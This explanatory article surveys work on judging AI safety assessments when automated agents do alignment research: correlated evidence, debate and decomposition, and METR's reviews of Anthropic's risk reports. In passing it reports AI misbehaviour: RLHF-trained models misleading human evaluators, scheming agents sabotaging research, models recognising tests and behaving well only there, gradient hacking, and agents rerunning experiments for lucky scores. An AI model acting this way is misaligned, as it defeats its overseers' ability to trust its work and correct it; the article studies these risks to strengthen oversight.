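Auditors check results one at a time. To decide whether to deploy a model, a developer combines many results into a safety assessment, an overall judgement of how likely the model is to be dangerous. Even if every result is correct, the developer can be far too confident in the assessment. Ten studies that each favour safety by 2 to 1 give combined odds of 1,024 to 1 if they are independent. But if they all depend on the same assumption, and it has an even chance of being wrong, the ten together provide no more evidence than one. Researchers have proposed ways to help people judge such assessments, but have tested them mostly on much easier questions.

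### How the plan could fail without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan that several researchers have proposed. A developer first confirms that its current agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Those agents then help align a more capable generation and assess whether it is scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the new generation joins the research and helps assess its own successor. People do a smaller share of the work with each generation.

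Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer will wrongly believe it has succeeded because the assessment contains errors that nobody noticed. They set aside the cases where the early agents are already scheming and sabotage the research, or where nobody finds a way to align the next generation, though the plan fails in those cases too. Suppose each assessment has a 5% chance of being wrongly reassuring. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%, and after that mistake a misaligned model helps write the later assessments.

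Other sciences have recovered from worse errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. But a developer that deploys a misaligned model may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

### Are errors in AI research harder to catch?

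People make mistakes in safety assessments too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-generated research may be harder to find. The evidence for those reasons varies a lot.

One reason is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. The remaining errors are therefore mostly subtle, like those that survive a first review. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides direct evidence of this effect on short tasks. After models were trained on human feedback, people with a few minutes per answer accepted the models' wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. It is less clear whether experts with more time would be fooled in the same way.

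Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. In a hypothetical example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The evidence for such mistakes is mixed. Kim and colleagues found 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. But most of the documented faults of automated researchers, such as rerunning an experiment until it gives a lucky score, also occur in human research. That may be partly because people more easily recognise faults they have seen before.

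There is better evidence for the claim that AI agents make more correlated errors than people do because many agents share weights, training data and training methods. Kohli found that models' errors were more correlated than people's when both classified sentences, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly errors in whole research projects are correlated.

The volume of AI research also makes shared errors harder to find, because ten studies form 45 pairs that might share a flaw, while 1,000 studies form 499,500. This matters only if an assessment needs that many studies. Reviewers may also feel pressure to work faster when they have more studies to check.

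Finally, a solution for very capable models might depend on arguments that people can't follow. This concern is theoretical so far, with no clear example from alignment research. Leike expects that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, which would postpone the problem. Leike's rule of discarding whatever people can't evaluate would exclude such arguments and any solution that depends on them.

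Agents may make this problem worse when they start inventing their own metrics. People invented the "performance gap recovered" score that Anthropic's agents optimised in April. If an agent designs the next such score and people miss a flaw in it, the flaw will affect every later study that optimises the score.

### Ten studies, one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that a chatbot acts like a character it learned from its training text. On this theory, a model that behaves honestly in a test is probably playing an honest character and will be honest elsewhere. If the theory is wrong, the tests may provide little evidence about what the model does outside them.

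Suppose a safe model passes all ten studies and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing each. A single pass is then twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the studies are independent, a dangerous model passes all ten with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, so ten passes are 1,024 times as likely from a safe model.

Now suppose that the theory has a probability w of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a dangerous model passes every study. If the theory is right, a dangerous model passes each study independently with probability q. Then:

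odds in favour of safety after n passes = 1 / (w + (1 − w) × q^n)

In every row of this table, q is set so that a single study still favours safety by exactly 2 to 1:

| Chance that the shared assumption is wrong | Odds after 1 study | Odds after 10 studies | Odds after 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | over 10^300 to 1 |
| 1% | 2 to 1 | 92 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10% | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
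| 40% | 2 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

As the number of studies grows, q^n shrinks towards zero and the odds approach 1/w. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, more studies of this kind can't push the odds above 10 to 1. Someone who treats the ten studies as independent would put the odds about a hundred times too high, even though every study is correct.

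Other kinds of study would help much more. In the 10% row, a study that also favours safety by 2 to 1 but doesn't depend on the theory would double the odds to 20 to 1. A study that tested the theory itself and cut its chance of being wrong from 10% to 1% would raise them to about 97 to 1. A laboratory should therefore have some of its agents test the assumptions that many of its results share, even if this produces no new safety method.

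That only works for assumptions somebody has noticed. Readers can easily see that two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal states, but it is much harder to see that their reviewers share a bias. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking), every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. These diagrams record which pieces of evidence depend on which others, and how strongly. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant described building a simpler tool that lists the assumptions and datasets several projects share. If a shared dataset turns out to be faulty, the tool shows which projects are in doubt. The participant hasn't yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of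 working.

Another participant compared the problem to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had priced bundles of loans using correlations from years when house prices only rose. Their models fitted those years well, then failed together when prices fell. Testing the models on held-out data from the same years would not have exposed this flaw.

### Would people simply trust AI research less?

One objection is that the paper overstates the danger of false confidence. People who know that AI-generated research contains mistakes will give it less weight, even if they can't find the mistakes. A laboratory might then learn only as much from millions of AI-written papers as from thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main problem is wasted effort, and decision makers change their beliefs little.

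This is a reasonable prediction about how careful readers would treat a single paper, but it doesn't solve the problem of combining many. Suppose a sceptical reader counts each study as favouring safety by only 1.05 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. If the reader treats the studies as independent, ten of them give odds of 1.6 to 1, but 1,000 give more than 10^21 to 1. The reader has to limit how much the whole collection can count, as well as how much each study counts. People may do this instinctively, but an agent that compiles an assessment by formula won't unless someone includes that limit.

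An engineer who tests AI in physical machines replied that part of the problem is easier to measure than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they missed. A developer could do the same for a language model instead of relying on one overall impression. The engineer concedes that this doesn't deal with correlated evidence or show that a test is relevant to alignment.

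Researchers who favour automation, such as Leike, make a similar argument about problems they can already measure. The audits in Anthropic's August study are good evidence that agents can do more than produce work that looks right. But anyone assessing a new model also has to judge how strongly such results are evidence about failures nobody has measured.

Others hope that agents will instead develop a theory of alignment from the ground up. A good theory could replace hundreds of overlapping experiments with a few arguments, and the safety assessment would then depend heavily on whether people could check the theory's premises.

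### Debate and decomposition

If people can't judge a whole argument, AI systems might help them judge it in pieces. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. One of them is AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, proposed with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

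Suppose an agent presents a safety argument with 1,024 steps, too many for a person to check. Its opponent claims there is a mistake in the second half, then says which quarter contains it, and keeps halving the section in this way. After ten choices, one step is left, and the judge only has to decide whether that step is sound. The whole argument fails if it isn't, and the opponent loses if it is. The method relies on the opponent to find the mistake and the judge to recognise it.

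Decomposition divides the work in advance. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI systems answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and use that model on harder questions. Recursive reward modelling trains assistants on tasks that people can evaluate, then uses those assistants to help people evaluate harder tasks.

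Debate experiments have had encouraging results on reading questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it, in front of judges who could not read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

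The judges in these experiments were limited mainly by missing information, and the debaters could quote the story to them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate helped weaker models judge when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks without that advantage, such as maths and coding. A safety assessment is even less like the reading questions, because no passage settles whether a model is dangerous. The models in all three studies are now old, so newer debaters and judges might do better or worse.

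### Why the parts may not add up

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to using these methods for safety assessments. One is that the pieces still require judgement. For example, an assessment might cite an experiment on a model organism, a small model that researchers deliberately trained to have a fault. Someone has to decide how far the results apply to a much larger model that developed differently. Experts may disagree, and splitting the question further may not produce anything they can look up or measure. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

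The other objection is that the existing methods don't explain how to combine uncertain, correlated answers. Debate works best when an argument is deductive, so that one false step defeats it, but the steps of a safety assessment usually hold only with some probability. Suppose an assessment needs five claims to be true, and judges correctly give each a 90% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 90%. If no two can be false at once, it is 50%. Judges who were right about every claim could therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

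Developers could instead train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design an experiment to show whether a new model is honest. To find out whether this worked, people would have to judge the new experiment, which is the task they were already struggling with.

Researchers can study these problems on questions whose answers are already known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts work that specialists can grade, or using finished research projects too recent for a model to have seen. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show how much debate or decomposition improves on ordinary review, if at all.

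### Condensing a thousand studies into five

An assessment would be easier to check if it rested on fewer studies. An agent could choose the most important ones, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which agents periodically carry out a small number of new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found.

Suppose 1,000 studies examine when different training methods make models deceptive, and an agent condenses them into five new experiments. To score this condensed set, a separate agent reads only the five experiments and tries to predict the conclusions of the original studies. If it predicts 900 correctly, while an agent that reads five randomly chosen studies predicts only 600, the condensed set has captured more of what the research found than the random set. People could then spend weeks checking five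 experiments instead of minutes on each of the 1,000 studies.

The score measures whether the condensed studies agree with the originals, which may be wrong. If all 1,000 studies used a faulty test for deception, five experiments with the same fault would predict their conclusions very well. People who examined five studies closely would be more likely to notice the fault, but the score would not reveal it. A laboratory could add a second score for predicting the results of new experiments that use different tests. The proposal is still an idea for future research, and Bowkis and colleagues report no trial of it.

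### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Developers already write safety assessments, and outsiders have started to check them. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The company had rated it very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

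Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this conclusion from eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing about it. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. These could partly fail together, because if models recognise tests and behave well in them, the tests of current models become less informative, and so does any experience with earlier models that came from similar tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

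The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

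So METR accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the argument for it. Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe today, but that reason weakens as models become more capable. The agreement between METR and Anthropic is also less independent than it looks. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could not have caught a problem that didn't show up in that version.

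METR had reached a similar verdict earlier in the year in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the same model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

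Evidence gathered after release is useful when a model turns out to be harmless, but if a model might cause a catastrophe, its developer needs to know before releasing it. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about these potentially catastrophic cases.

The May review also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey about how they used the model had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR had more serious complaints about the survey, including its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The miscount was easy to correct once somebody noticed it, but deciding how much evidence a staff survey provides about catastrophic risk requires judgement.

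### What outsiders are allowed to show

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change any conclusions before publication. METR's more thorough November investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had much more access for this investigation, but the public saw less of what it relied on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

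METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have judged differently. One important example is whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers this plausible, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from the models were low.

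Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, so investigators should gather new evidence about the main risks instead of only checking what a company has written. If they publish that evidence, other scientists can look for assumptions that the company and its reviewers shared without noticing, and can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible. For example, METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code.
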